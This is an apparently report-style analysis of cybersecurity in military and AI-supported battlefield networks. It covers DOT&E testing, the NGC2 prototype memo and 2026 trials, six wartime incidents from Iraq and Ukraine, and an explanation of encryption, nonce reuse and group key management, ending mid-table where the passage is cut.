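In nine missions in fiscal 2025, specialist teams tried to enter secure facilities and then checked whether physical access let them get into the computers. At several facilities it did, and DOT&E judged that the weaknesses could affect missions. Encrypting data sent between buildings gives limited protection if an intruder can reach a machine that holds the decrypted data.

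Testers also worked on tactical data links, the standard radio networks on which military units exchange tracks, orders and targeting data. The program worked with an Air Force office that studies the cyber resilience of weapons to run events on how an enemy could combine cyber and radio attacks. Many of these events concerned military or civilian data links. DOT&E published the subject of this work but not the results, so the public record doesn't show whether the links are secure.

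The Joint Fires Network, a system for sharing targeting data between the US services, received more attention than any other single project. The US command for the Pacific has made it a priority. The program published six cyber assessments of the network for its developers in fiscal 2025, including one during joint exercises. According to DOT&E, the assessments identified potential vulnerabilities early enough for the developers to start repairs. The results also helped the network gain approval for a device that passes data between networks with different levels of secrecy. This is good evidence that repeated testing finds problems, but DOT&E did not say how many remained.

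Tests of AI are at an earlier stage. In fiscal 2023 the program was running tabletop exercises and working out what tools a red team would need to attack a model. In October 2024 it took part in an event at a Navy laboratory where AI-supported attackers faced AI-supported defenders, and it later held three working groups on methods. DOT&E reported no failure rates for military AI under attack, and most of this work was still about how to test it.

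### The memo on NGC2

The best-documented case of weak security in an AI-supported battlefield network comes from a leaked memo. In 2025 Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build an NGC2 prototype with partners including the data-analysis company Palantir. Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks later. In the memo, written on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, said the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

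BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries a Reuters report on the memo, describes three main problems:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need for the information.
- The system kept no record of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

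These problems make one another worse. An enemy who stole one soldier's login could have read everything on the platform, and without records the Army might never have learned what the enemy took. A flaw in an outside application could have given the enemy another way in. Chiulli therefore warned that an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes a complaint that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

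The Army and the companies replied that the memo was out of date or did not apply to them. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process to rank and reduce vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had identified and resolved the risks in that earlier version. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform.

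In these replies, the Army and the companies did not deny that the prototype had the problems on 5 September. Palantir's answer was about its own product, but the memo counted software flaws in other firms' applications. The claim that the Army has since fixed the problems is plausible, because engineers can add access rules and activity records to a prototype fairly quickly. But neither the Army nor the companies released a second assessment that would let outsiders confirm the fixes.

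The memo reports Chiulli's review of the platform's controls, and no published account describes a red team breaking into the platform. A vulnerability that "needs assessment" may turn out to be harmless, so the 200 may not all give an attacker a way in. The memo is much stronger evidence of the missing controls, because letting every user see everything is a design fault whether or not an attacker has exploited it.

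It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from connection itself. Putting many firms' applications on one platform does let each firm's mistakes affect more of the system. But the Army could have connected the same applications with strict access rules and full records, and the memo would then have reported far fewer problems. The haste that Chiulli described may have mattered as much as the number of connections.

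### The trials of 2026

The Army continued with monthly tests. According to GAO, the Army's own evaluators concluded after one in January and February 2026, several months after the memo, that NGC2's communications were resilient and effective, although the test had not fully stressed them. The evaluators left a review of the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive emerging threats for future tests.

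The May 2026 exercise in Colorado, Ivy Mass, was harder. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) reports that it was the first time the Army had combined jamming, space, satellite-navigation and cyber threats against the NGC2 design while units were manoeuvring. The attackers had 11 cyber red-team units and a dozen high-powered jammers. The soldiers had to cope with equipment that actually stopped working, whereas many exercises only tell a unit that it has lost its communications. The main exception was satellite navigation, which US rules do not allow the Army to jam, so other devices imitated the effect.

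The attackers did best when they weakened communications without cutting them off. The soldiers mistook the partial jamming for an equipment fault, spent their time troubleshooting, and didn't at first think to use the sensors that would have revealed the jammer. Breaking Defense gives no comparable results for the 11 cyber units, such as how many got in or how long they stayed.

*Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a small device that engineers used to create some of the interference in the exercise. They fitted it into the cable between a vehicle's computers and its satellite or cellular equipment. It degraded the connection as a jammer would, but without transmitting over the air or disturbing civilian networks, and it let the team repeat the same conditions. Reports of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The increase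 reflects how much more interference the testers caused, and possibly better reporting, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable NGC2 is compared with older networks.

In July about 10,000 soldiers took the system to the Mojave Desert for ten days. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that they tested more than 90 technologies and liked live tracking of friendly forces and some AI-supported applications. They also had fairly frequent connection problems. Some equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Soldiers told Axios that they kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use the tablets.

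The lost connections show that the network was not yet reliably available, but nobody has publicly blamed them on an enemy, and heat may explain a good part of them. In *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, Borgeson (2026) explains that a simulation team sent the network messages from imaginary units and could raise the volume of traffic to see how the system coped. More than 100 assessors recorded the results. The team had not yet added its fuller model of non-kinetic effects, which its director hoped to have in place by the next experiment, so the July trial tested how the network handled load better than how it withstood attack.

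By then the Army was scanning every vendor's application in response to the memo's complaint about outside software. Officials told Axios that it had also excluded vendors who could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command had run defensive assessments alongside the tests for a year and passed the findings to the developers.

The automatic quarantine of a suspicious application is encouraging because it shows that NGC2 can now detect unusual behaviour and react to it. According to the memo, the Army previously could not see what users were doing. But the Army did not say whether anybody had tampered with the application. If nobody had, the quarantine was a false alarm, and frequent false alarms would cut soldiers off from tools they need. Testers could measure both missed attacks and false alarms by planting a known number of malicious applications among harmless ones and reporting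 how many of each the monitors isolated.

The Army had chosen its main supplier before the July trial, announcing in June that Anduril would lead the common data layer and keep Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). DefenseScoop values the wider ten-year contract at up to $20 billion.

### How much the tests can prove

DOT&E selects programmes to oversee because they are expensive, provide a critical capability or interest Congress, so its pass rates may not apply to cheap drones or commercial software. Its fiscal 2025 report has no chapter on NGC2. Practical problems also affect which systems are tested. The Navy postponed a planned cyber test of one type of warship and its mine-hunting equipment because the ship was unavailable.

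Testers cannot attack every part of the systems they select. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, and its list of common limitations includes networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers. In fiscal 2022, contracts with commercial cloud companies also prevented the Pentagon from independently testing infrastructure that held some of its classified data. Later contracts required such tests, but DOT&E reported in fiscal 2023 that limited access had still prevented them.

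Commanders also limit what the attackers can do, because an exercise that collapses on its first day provides no training. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E said that the attacks in most exercises fell well below what an advanced enemy would do and were seldom allowed to cause realistic damage. Commands in fiscal 2025 still preferred controlled, low-impact effects. These restrictions probably make the networks look safer than they are. But the results can also make a network look weaker than it is when the red team starts with access, because such a test shows little about how hard it would be for an enemy to get in.

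Secrecy makes both problems harder to judge. DOT&E gives the detailed findings to the commands and keeps them classified because an enemy could use them. Outsiders get statements such as "generally successful" without the number of attempts, so they cannot calculate a success rate or compare one network with another.

No published assessment compares attacks on the same network with different links, which is the most important gap in the evidence on interconnection. Networks with more connections also tend to have newer software, more suppliers and less experienced users, and any of these could explain a failure. To measure the effect of connections, testers would have to attack the same network twice, with the same red team, time and defenders, and change only the links. In the 24-node network, for example, they could give an attacker one captured drone and count how often the attacker reached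 the command system, then add the direct video link and repeat the trial.

A Navy test comes fairly close to such a comparison, and its result goes against the simplest version of the claim. In November 2024, the Navy tested the cybersecurity of a new infrared sensor pod for its F/A-18 fighter on the ground. DOT&E concluded that installing the pod added no cyber risk to the aircraft. A single pod is very different from a division's network, but the result shows that a new component need not make a system measurably easier to attack. The red teams used access in one region against another, which supports the opposite concern, that existing connections can spread the damage. Both results fit the theory that a connection's effect depends on what it lets an intruder do.

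### Fewer people to run the tests

Independent evidence may now become scarcer. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. He argued that some of the office's work was redundant and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

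The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). It had stayed between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024 (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation, a merger or the end of testing, so the drop of 92 does not measure how many weapons escaped scrutiny.

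GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to follow, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The office also had gaps in its expertise on electronic warfare, which is needed to judge attacks by radio. GAO did not find a weapon that had already reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

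The office also oversees few programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fastest route for buying equipment. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Army buys some NGC2 equipment through this route. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

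## What has happened to military networks in war?

Real incidents are a useful check on red-team test results because wartime enemies don't follow the rules that commanders set for red teams. Six public cases, five of them from Ukraine, have enough detail to compare how the attacker got in, which security property failed and whether cryptography would have helped. The evidence is generally better on how each attack worked than on how it affected the fighting.

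### Drone video in Iraq

The Predator, a remotely piloted US drone, sent live video by radio to ground stations. On some aircraft the video link had no encryption, so anyone in range could receive the video without breaking into a system. Militants in Iraq regularly recorded it with $26 off-the-shelf software, according to Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009), which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal report. US officials had no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

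The video could have shown the militants which roads and buildings US forces were watching. That information would be valuable, but this doesn't show that a mission failed. Stars and Stripes' *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video* (2012) recounts that US forces found some of the video on a militant's laptop, so it is well established that the militants had it. The claim that Iran supported the group depends on statements by US officials.

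Encryption would have prevented the interception of Predator video. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin suggested why the video was unencrypted. When engineers designed the Predator in the mid-1990s, video encryption equipment was uncommon and would have added weight and cost, and the United States saw no major enemy able to intercept the signal. By the time that changed, the military owned many ground stations built for unencrypted video.

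Bellovin also pointed to the difficulty of key management (making, distributing, replacing and revoking keys). Many receivers need the key to a broadcast. If they all shared one key, capturing a single ground station would compromise it, and more careful schemes are complicated to run in the field. Schneier, in *Intercepting Predator Video*, likewise called encrypting the data "the easiest part". Some officials worried that encryption would slow the sharing of urgent video with allies, according to a Journal passage quoted in Willison (2009), *17th December 2009*.

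Some people argued that the risk was small because the signal was weak and travelled only in a straight line. Bellovin replied that a drone at 1,500 metres has a line of sight of almost 140 kilometres over flat ground, and that a good antenna makes up for low power. A circle of that radius covers about 60,000 square kilometres.

Encrypting the drones' video feeds took years. On the day the story broke, an unnamed defence official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of" (*US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents*, 2009). But the Air Force did not expect to finish encrypting the fleet until 2014, according to Route Fifty's *Encryption of Predator video feeds will take time* (2009). In October 2012, Stars and Stripes reported that more than half of the Predators and the larger Reapers were still broadcasting unencrypted video.

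### Satellite modems on the first day of the invasion

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband internet across Europe. Operators on the ground can send commands to many customers' modems at once. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker used this ability to knock tens of thousands of modems offline.

*KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, by the satellite's American owner, Viasat, describes how the attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach an internal network over an encrypted connection. The attacker moved from there to the part of the network that managed the modems and sent them genuine management commands, which overwrote data they needed to get online. Modems inside Ukraine had also begun to flood the service with traffic shortly after 3 a.m. UTC. In the 45 minutes from about 4.15, large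 numbers of modems across Europe went offline.

The attack put modems out of service, but Viasat found no sign that the attacker had read customers' data. A factory reset could restore a modem, but sending a new one was often quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the time it published its account. The damage stayed within one consumer section of the network, run by a contractor, and did not reach the government and mobile users whom Viasat managed directly. This fits the earlier calculations about zones, although losing tens of thousands of modems in one zone at once is still a large loss.

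The attack's military effect is unclear. The timing suggests that the attacker wanted to disrupt Ukrainian communications as the invasion began, and most active KA-SAT modems in Ukraine went offline. But Viasat doesn't say who was using them, and army units can use consumer modems too.

Britain, the European Union and the United States all blamed Russia for the KA-SAT attack, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*. The public technical evidence is less conclusive than their statements. The security company SentinelOne found, with medium confidence, similarities between the program that wiped the modems and earlier malware that the FBI had attributed to Russia (Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack*). Aerospace America notes that three investigations agree that the attackers got in through the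 VPN, but the three may not be fully independent, because one was Viasat's own and another worked from open sources.

The attacker sent commands to the modems from inside their management system, so more encryption would not have stopped this attack. Signing the commands would not have helped either if the system signed them automatically. Requiring a second person to approve any command to thousands of modems, using a key kept off the management network, would have made the attack harder.

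### Captured tablets in Ukraine

Ukrainian officers carry Android tablets that connect them to shared battle maps and planning systems. One of these systems, Delta, shows enemy positions in real time. In August 2023 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, announced that Russian military intelligence had captured tablets on the battlefield and planned to use the tablets' existing access to spread malware and get into the planning system. The SBU had found nearly ten malware samples.

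Agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand described one set of malicious tools for Android devices in the *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*, published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The malware copied files from infected devices, including data from military applications and stored login details. It also gave the attackers remote access and searched for other machines on the local network, which would have helped them reach more of the network. The agencies rated its sophistication as only low to medium. Its makers had hardly tried to hide it, perhaps because many Android devices have no software for detecting intruders.

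The files on the infected tablets did not stay confidential, and encryption may have helped hide the theft. The agencies thought the malware probably sent the stolen files through the tablets' own VPN, where they would blend in with the encrypted traffic that defenders expected to see.

The SBU said it had kept Russia from reaching sensitive information, such as where Ukrainian forces were deployed. But some malware samples collected the settings of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Russia could use to locate units. Illia Vitiuk, who led the SBU's cyber department, told NPR that the hackers might have learned about "hundreds" of devices, out of thousands in the country (*Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations*, 2023). Ukrainian security experts complained to NPR that the government had not been open about what Russia had stolen. Russia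 therefore probably got useful data from individual devices without gaining free access to the whole system.

Vitiuk credited the way the platforms were divided. Each user could open only some parts, so a captured tablet exposed roughly what its owner had been allowed to see. A captured tablet would have been far more damaging on the early NGC2 prototype, which didn't limit what each user could open.

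The attribution is strong. The SBU and agencies from five other countries blamed Sandworm, a hacking group they link to Russian military intelligence. These governments support Ukraine, but they published enough technical detail for outside researchers to check much of the analysis.

Cryptography could have reduced the harm but not prevented it. Encrypted storage protects a tablet that is locked when the enemy picks it up, and the army can revoke the tablet's keys once it knows the tablet is missing. Neither measure protects data that malware reads after the tablet has decrypted it for its user. Russian hackers also tried to get into Delta without capturing a tablet. NPR describes a fake Delta website that collected passwords in 2022, and deceptive emails that the hackers sent to Delta users from real Ukrainian military accounts.

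### The artillery application and the losses that shrank

An earlier Ukrainian case shows how easily people can overstate the effect of a hack. A Ukrainian artillery officer wrote an Android application that helped crews aim the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. It cut the time to process a target from minutes to under 15 seconds, and the officer said about 9,000 soldiers used it.

In December 2016, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Danger Close* that Russian hackers had put malware into a copy of the application and distributed it on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. The malware could collect messages and a phone's rough location, so confidentiality failed on any phone that ran it. The figure of 9,000 counts users of the genuine application, not infected phones.

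CrowdStrike then linked the malware to deaths and lost guns. It said that Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30s, a higher share than for any other type of artillery, and that the infected application might have contributed. It attributed the loss figures to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank. But the institute disavowed the report and said that CrowdStrike had never contacted it, according to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017). SecurityWeek reported that the figures came from a pro-Russian website.

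In March 2017 CrowdStrike cut the estimate from 80% to 15–20% and deleted the sentence about the malware's contribution. The new figure leaves out an entire battalion that Russia captured in Crimea. CrowdStrike's original post now has a correction at the top, but the 80% figure still appears further down.

Even the higher figure would not have shown that the malware caused Ukraine to lose any guns. Showing that would require comparing losses in batteries whose phones were infected with losses in similar batteries whose phones were clean. There are also reasons to doubt that the effect was large. The malware did not use satellite navigation and could estimate a position only from mobile phone masts. The analyst Jeffrey Carr, quoted in SecurityWeek, thought this too imprecise to track anyone given Ukraine's poor coverage. NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) concludes in *Use of malware to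 track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)* that Russian-backed forces still needed drones to find the guns, but that the stolen data might have made attacks more frequent and precise.

CrowdStrike has stood by its central claim that the malware was planted by Fancy Bear, a group it links to Russian military intelligence. Its main evidence was that only this group was known to use the underlying code. Other researchers replied that an attacker can fake similarities in code, and Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the hack had happened. There is fairly good evidence that an infected application existed, weaker evidence of who infected it, and hardly any evidence that it had an effect on the battlefield.

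A digital signature might have stopped the altered copy, but only if the phones already held the genuine developer's public key and refused software signed with any other key. A soldier who downloads an application from a forum for the first time usually cannot know which key is the developer's.

### Russian drones on Starlink

The best-documented cases of 2026 involve Starlink, the satellite service that Ukraine's army depends on most. Anyone can buy a terminal, and Russian units had used them for communications at fixed positions since at least the end of 2023. Khimich writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026) that in December 2025 Russian units also began using the terminals to guide drones on a large scale. A Russian unit called Rubikon used live video to attack moving vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in the western Donbas, according to Meduza's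 *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). On 26 January a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours.

Ukraine responded with speed limits and a list of approved terminals. Since 2 February, a terminal anywhere in the country has worked only if its identifiers are on the list, which Ukraine compiles and SpaceX enforces. Civilians register at post offices and public service centres, while the army and businesses use separate channels. Khimich reports that a Russian agent then registered more than 1,000 terminals.

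This was a form of authenticity failure. The network could check that a terminal was on the list, but could not detect that the person who had added it was working for Russia. Russia's use of Starlink for drones is well supported, since both Khimich and Meduza describe it. The number of false registrations comes from Khimich's article, and it is not a count of the terminals Russia used in attacks.

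Better cryptography would not have helped, because a terminal can authenticate correctly and still belong to an enemy. Stricter checks at registration would make fraud harder, but they would also delay civilians who need a connection. Khimich thinks this conflict cannot be fully resolved as long as a service with military uses is sold openly.

### A supplier slows the link

Ukrainian forces mostly kept their own connections through the early limits because they used Starshield, SpaceX's military service. In October 2026 the limits reached Starshield too. On the night of 13–14 October, Ukrainian drones began to lose their connections when they flew fast. According to Meduza, the threshold was 160 km/h on the first day and 60–80 km/h on the next, then rose again. Several operations failed. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones fly at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor that loses its link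 above 160 km/h cannot chase one down.

Three officials, two of them American, told Reuters that someone in the White House had ordered the limits on SpaceX's Starshield service for Ukraine (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). The limits involved no intruder and began during a dispute over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that President Trump had made the request, and the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction" (h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026).

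Later events make a malfunction hard to believe. Trump announced on 23 October that Ukraine had its access back (Vedomosti's *Трамп заявил о восстановлении доступа Украины к Starshield*, 2026). By 12 November President Zelenskyy was telling reporters that the restrictions had returned (Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026), and three days later he said they were hindering the interception of Russian drones (Scripps News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*, 2026). Military sources told Myronyshena that the limits covered only occupied land and were hampering Ukraine's strikes there (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). A fault would be unlikely to follow a front line, so somebody probably chose the setting, though it is less certain who gave the order.

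The link became unavailable even though its encryption could have been working perfectly. Encryption protects a message from the company that carries it, but does not guarantee that the company will deliver it. The only technical protection against losing service this way is a second route controlled by a different party, or a drone that can finish its task without a link.

### Comparing the cases

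| Case | What let the attacker in | Property that failed | Would cryptography have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator video | Unencrypted broadcast | Confidentiality | Yes, if troops could manage the keys |
| KA-SAT modems | Misconfigured access to the management network | Availability | No, though a second key for mass commands might have |
| Infamous Chisel | Captured tablets | Confidentiality | No, but it could limit the loss |
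| Artillery application | Altered software on a forum | Confidentiality | Possibly, with signatures the phones could check |
| Starlink registrations | False entries on an approved list | Authenticity | No |
| Starshield limits | The supplier's control of the service | Availability | No |

Missing encryption was the main problem only in Iraq. In the other cases, the attacker controlled a machine, an account or the service itself, and the encryption either worked as designed or was irrelevant. Encryption matters more than these cases suggest. When an enemy records a signal but cannot read it, there is no incident to report, so the attacks that encryption stops hardly ever become public.

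The cases partly support the claim that connection widens the attack surface. A single intruder could disable tens of thousands of KA-SAT modems because one route reached them all, whereas a captured tablet exposed much less because Ukraine had limited what each user could open. Isolating a network does not fully protect it. In 2011, a virus that recorded pilots' keystrokes infected the computers that controlled Predators and Reapers at a US base in Nevada. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the virus arrived on removable drives, which carried it past the separation between classified and public networks.

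Few of the attacked systems relied on AI, and none of the published accounts describes an attack on an AI model. People flew the Predators and watched their video, and the artillery application did arithmetic. The cases are still relevant to NGC2 and similar networks because those networks use the same kinds of radios, tablets, management systems and commercial satellites. But the cases provide no evidence about how often an enemy can fool a military model in combat, or what happens when one does.

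Public cases are also a selected sample, because an attack becomes known only if someone discovers it and wants to disclose it. Vitiuk said the SBU published its findings partly to expose Russian methods and help allies defend themselves. Viasat had customers to reassure, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of attack it described. Armies have good reasons to keep quiet about intrusions that are ongoing or that caused them to lose a battle. Russian networks are also missing from the list, although Ukraine and its allies have strong reasons to attack them. The six cases are enough to establish that a type of failure happens in war, but not to estimate how common it is.

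## How does cryptography protect messages between machines?

Suppose drone 7, one of the 20 drones in the 24-node network, uses its own AI model to spot an enemy vehicle. The drone writes a target report of about 100 bytes with the vehicle's type and coordinates, the time and a confidence score. A ground station and the field server relay the report to the command system over radio links that the enemy can listen to and transmit on. Protecting the report takes several steps, each of which guards against a different attack.

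Many drones come with none of these protections. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) explain in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* that MAVLink, a common protocol for controlling commercial drones, neither encrypts messages nor checks who sent them. They built a prototype for army use in which a small program at each end of the link wraps ordinary MAVLink messages in protected ones. This adds the protection without rewriting the drone's software.

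### From the drone to the command system

Drone 7 and the command system first exchange certificates signed by a trusted machine called a certificate authority. Certificates are public, so anyone could send a copy of drone 7's. Each machine therefore uses its private key to sign a random number the other has just chosen, which only the certificate's real owner can do. This gives the connection authenticity in both directions. An ordinary secure website proves its identity to the visitor's browser, but the browser usually doesn't prove its identity to the website. A military network that did the same would let an enemy connect as a drone and submit false reports.

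The two machines then agree on a secret key while the enemy listens. The standard method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. It works like this with tiny numbers:

1. Both machines know the numbers 2 and 29, which need not be secret.
2. Drone 7 picks a secret number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ ÷ 29, which is 3.
3. The command system picks a secret number, 12, and sends the remainder of 2¹² ÷ 29, which is 7.
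4. Drone 7 works out the remainder of 7⁵ ÷ 29 and gets 16. The command system works out the remainder of 3¹² ÷ 29 and also gets 16.

The enemy has heard 3 and 7 but not 16. Anyone could find the secret numbers in this example by trying every possibility, but today's computers cannot do so when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Rebolo and colleagues use a version based on elliptic curves, which gives similar protection with shorter numbers. A large quantum computer could break both versions, so armies have begun to replace them.

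Key agreement alone does not prove who sent a message, so the machines sign the numbers they exchange. Otherwise, an enemy between them could agree on one key with the drone and another with the command system, then read and change everything while passing it on. Because authentication takes time, the machines do it once per connection and use symmetric encryption for the messages that follow. Rebolo and colleagues cite a similar design in which a drone and a ground station took about 213 milliseconds to authenticate each other.

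A drone and its command system can protect a report with AES-GCM, which Preuß Mattsson calls the most widely used authenticated encryption in the world in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*. AES uses a 256-bit key and a changing number to produce a stream of bits that looks random. The drone compares this stream with the report bit by bit, writing 0 where the two match and 1 where they differ. The command system produces the same stream and compares it with the encrypted report in the same way, which restores the original. This step keeps the report confidential.

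On its own, this kind of encryption does not prevent tampering. An enemy who flips one bit of the encrypted report flips the same bit of the decrypted report, and so can change the coordinates without being able to read them. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) therefore adds a tag, a short value that depends on the key and every bit of the message. To check the report's integrity, the command system recomputes the tag and discards the report if the two values differ. The tag can also cover data that the drone leaves unencrypted, such as the destination address, so relays can read the address but cannot change it undetected. Shorter tags save radio capacity but are easier to guess. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST says it will stop supporting GCM tags shorter than 96 bits.

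A recording of the report would still have a valid tag. To provide freshness, drone 7 numbers its messages, and the command system refuses any number it has already accepted. This stops repeats, but if the enemy blocks the original and transmits a recording an hour later, the command system will accept it because it has not received that number before. The report therefore needs a time as well. The prototype by Rebolo and colleagues discards any message outside a 400-millisecond window, so the nodes' clocks have to agree closely and the window has to be longer than the slowest genuine delay. In their tests, messages took roughly 100 times as long over the army radios as over Wi-Fi, so a window that suits one kind of link may reject genuine messages on another.

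Drone 7 also signs the report itself, because only the machines that share the key can check the tag, and either of them could have made it. The signature stays with the report after decryption, so an artillery unit's fire-control program, or an investigator a year later, can check that the report came from drone 7 and not from someone who had taken over the command system. An elliptic-curve signature, the common kind, adds 64 bytes to the 100-byte report.

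When the report arrives, the command system checks the tag, number, time and signature, and whether anyone has revoked drone 7's certificate. It should also check whether drone 7 is allowed to send target reports. In Rebolo and colleagues' design, the certificate only establishes which node is sending. The commander signs a separate credential that lists what the node may do on a particular link, and until when. Army radios with strong built-in encryption do not distinguish identity from permission, so if the enemy captures a ground station, its radio will still encrypt unauthorised commands.

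### Why the counter must never repeat

The changing number that AES takes as an input is called a nonce. The most important rule NIST (2007) set for GCM is that no sender may use the same nonce twice with the same key. NIST calls this requirement "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

A repeated nonce produces the same stream of bits twice. Suppose the stream is 0110, which encrypts the message 1011 as 1101 and the message 1000 as 1110. Writing a 1 wherever the two encrypted messages differ and a 0 wherever they match gives 0011. The original messages give the same result because the stream cancels out. An enemy who knows or guesses one message can therefore work out the other, and target reports are easier to guess because they follow a fixed format.

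The damage to integrity is worse. In GCM, the tag has the form

tag = *P*(*H*) + *M*

where *P* is a polynomial built from the encrypted message, *H* is a secret value that stays the same for as long as the key does, and *M* is a mask that depends on the nonce. The enemy can see the tag and work out *P*, but each message gives one equation with two unknowns. If the nonce repeats, two messages share the same *M*, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it. That leaves one equation in *H* alone, usually with only a few solutions. An enemy who knows *H* can forge tags without ever learning the encryption key.

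Böck, Zauner and colleagues (2016), in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, scanned the internet's secure web servers and found 184 that made the mistake of repeating nonces, including some belonging to banks and a credit card company. Twenty-three of them always used zero. Some of the others probably had a random-number generator that failed without their software detecting it. Connections to these servers still looked normal, so a unit can't assume its encryption is sound just because messages are getting through.

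Böck and colleagues recommend using a counter for the nonce instead of random numbers. NIST suggests 32 bits that identify the device followed by a 64-bit counter. At 1,000 messages a second, the counter would last more than 500 million years. With random 64-bit values, the chance of a repeat would reach about 40% after roughly 50 days at that rate. Random values may be acceptable for a key that lasts one flight, but not for one that stays in a ground station for months.

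Drones are especially at risk of reusing nonces because crews change their batteries several times a day. If the counter restarts at zero with the old key still loaded, every message repeats a nonce. NIST requires designers to prevent this. A drone might reserve numbers in batches, saving "20,000" to permanent memory before it uses number 10,000, and start again from 20,000 after any loss of power. If it can't recover a safe value, it has to stop encrypting until it gets a new key. If a technician copies one drone's settings, including its device number, onto another and both use the same group key, they will repeat each other's nonces from the first message.

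### Keys for a whole network

The 24-node network would need 276 keys if every pair of nodes had its own. Certificates let two nodes agree on a key when they need one, so nobody has to deliver all 276 in advance. But with pairwise keys, sending an order to all 20 drones would still take 20 encryptions and 20 transmissions. If all 24 nodes share a group key, the sender can encrypt the order once and broadcast it.

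If the enemy captures a drone, the unit has to give the other 23 nodes a new group key. It cannot encrypt the new key with the old one, because the captured drone has the old key and could decrypt the message. The obvious method is to send 23 messages, each encrypted with a different node's own key.

In *Key Management for Multicast*, Wallner, Harder and Agee (1999), who worked at NSA, the US intelligence agency that also protects classified government systems, described a more efficient method that arranges the nodes in a tree. In the 24-node network, each node has its own key, each pair of neighbours shares a key, and so does each group of four and each group of eight. Nodes 1 to 16 share a further key, and all 24 share the group key. A key server outside the group knows all the keys.

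Suppose the enemy captures node 1. It holds six keys, and the server has to replace the five that other nodes also use, starting with the smallest group:

1. The server sends node 2 a new pair key, encrypted with node 2's own key (one message).
2. It sends a new key for the group of four, once encrypted with the new pair key for node 2 and once with the key that nodes 3 and 4 share (two messages).
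3. It sends a new key for the group of eight, once for nodes 2–4 and once for nodes 5–8 (two messages).
4. It sends a new key for the group of 16, once for nodes 2–8 and once for nodes 9–16 (two messages).
5. It sends a new group key, once for nodes 2–16 and once for nodes 17–24 (two messages).

That makes nine messages instead of 23, and node 1 cannot decrypt any of them. The saving grows with the network, because doubling the number of nodes adds only two messages. For 500 nodes, the tree needs at most 17 messages instead of 499.

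| Arrangement for 24 nodes | Keys each node stores | Messages to remove one node | What a captured drone exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per pair | 23 | A notice to stop using its keys | Its own links |
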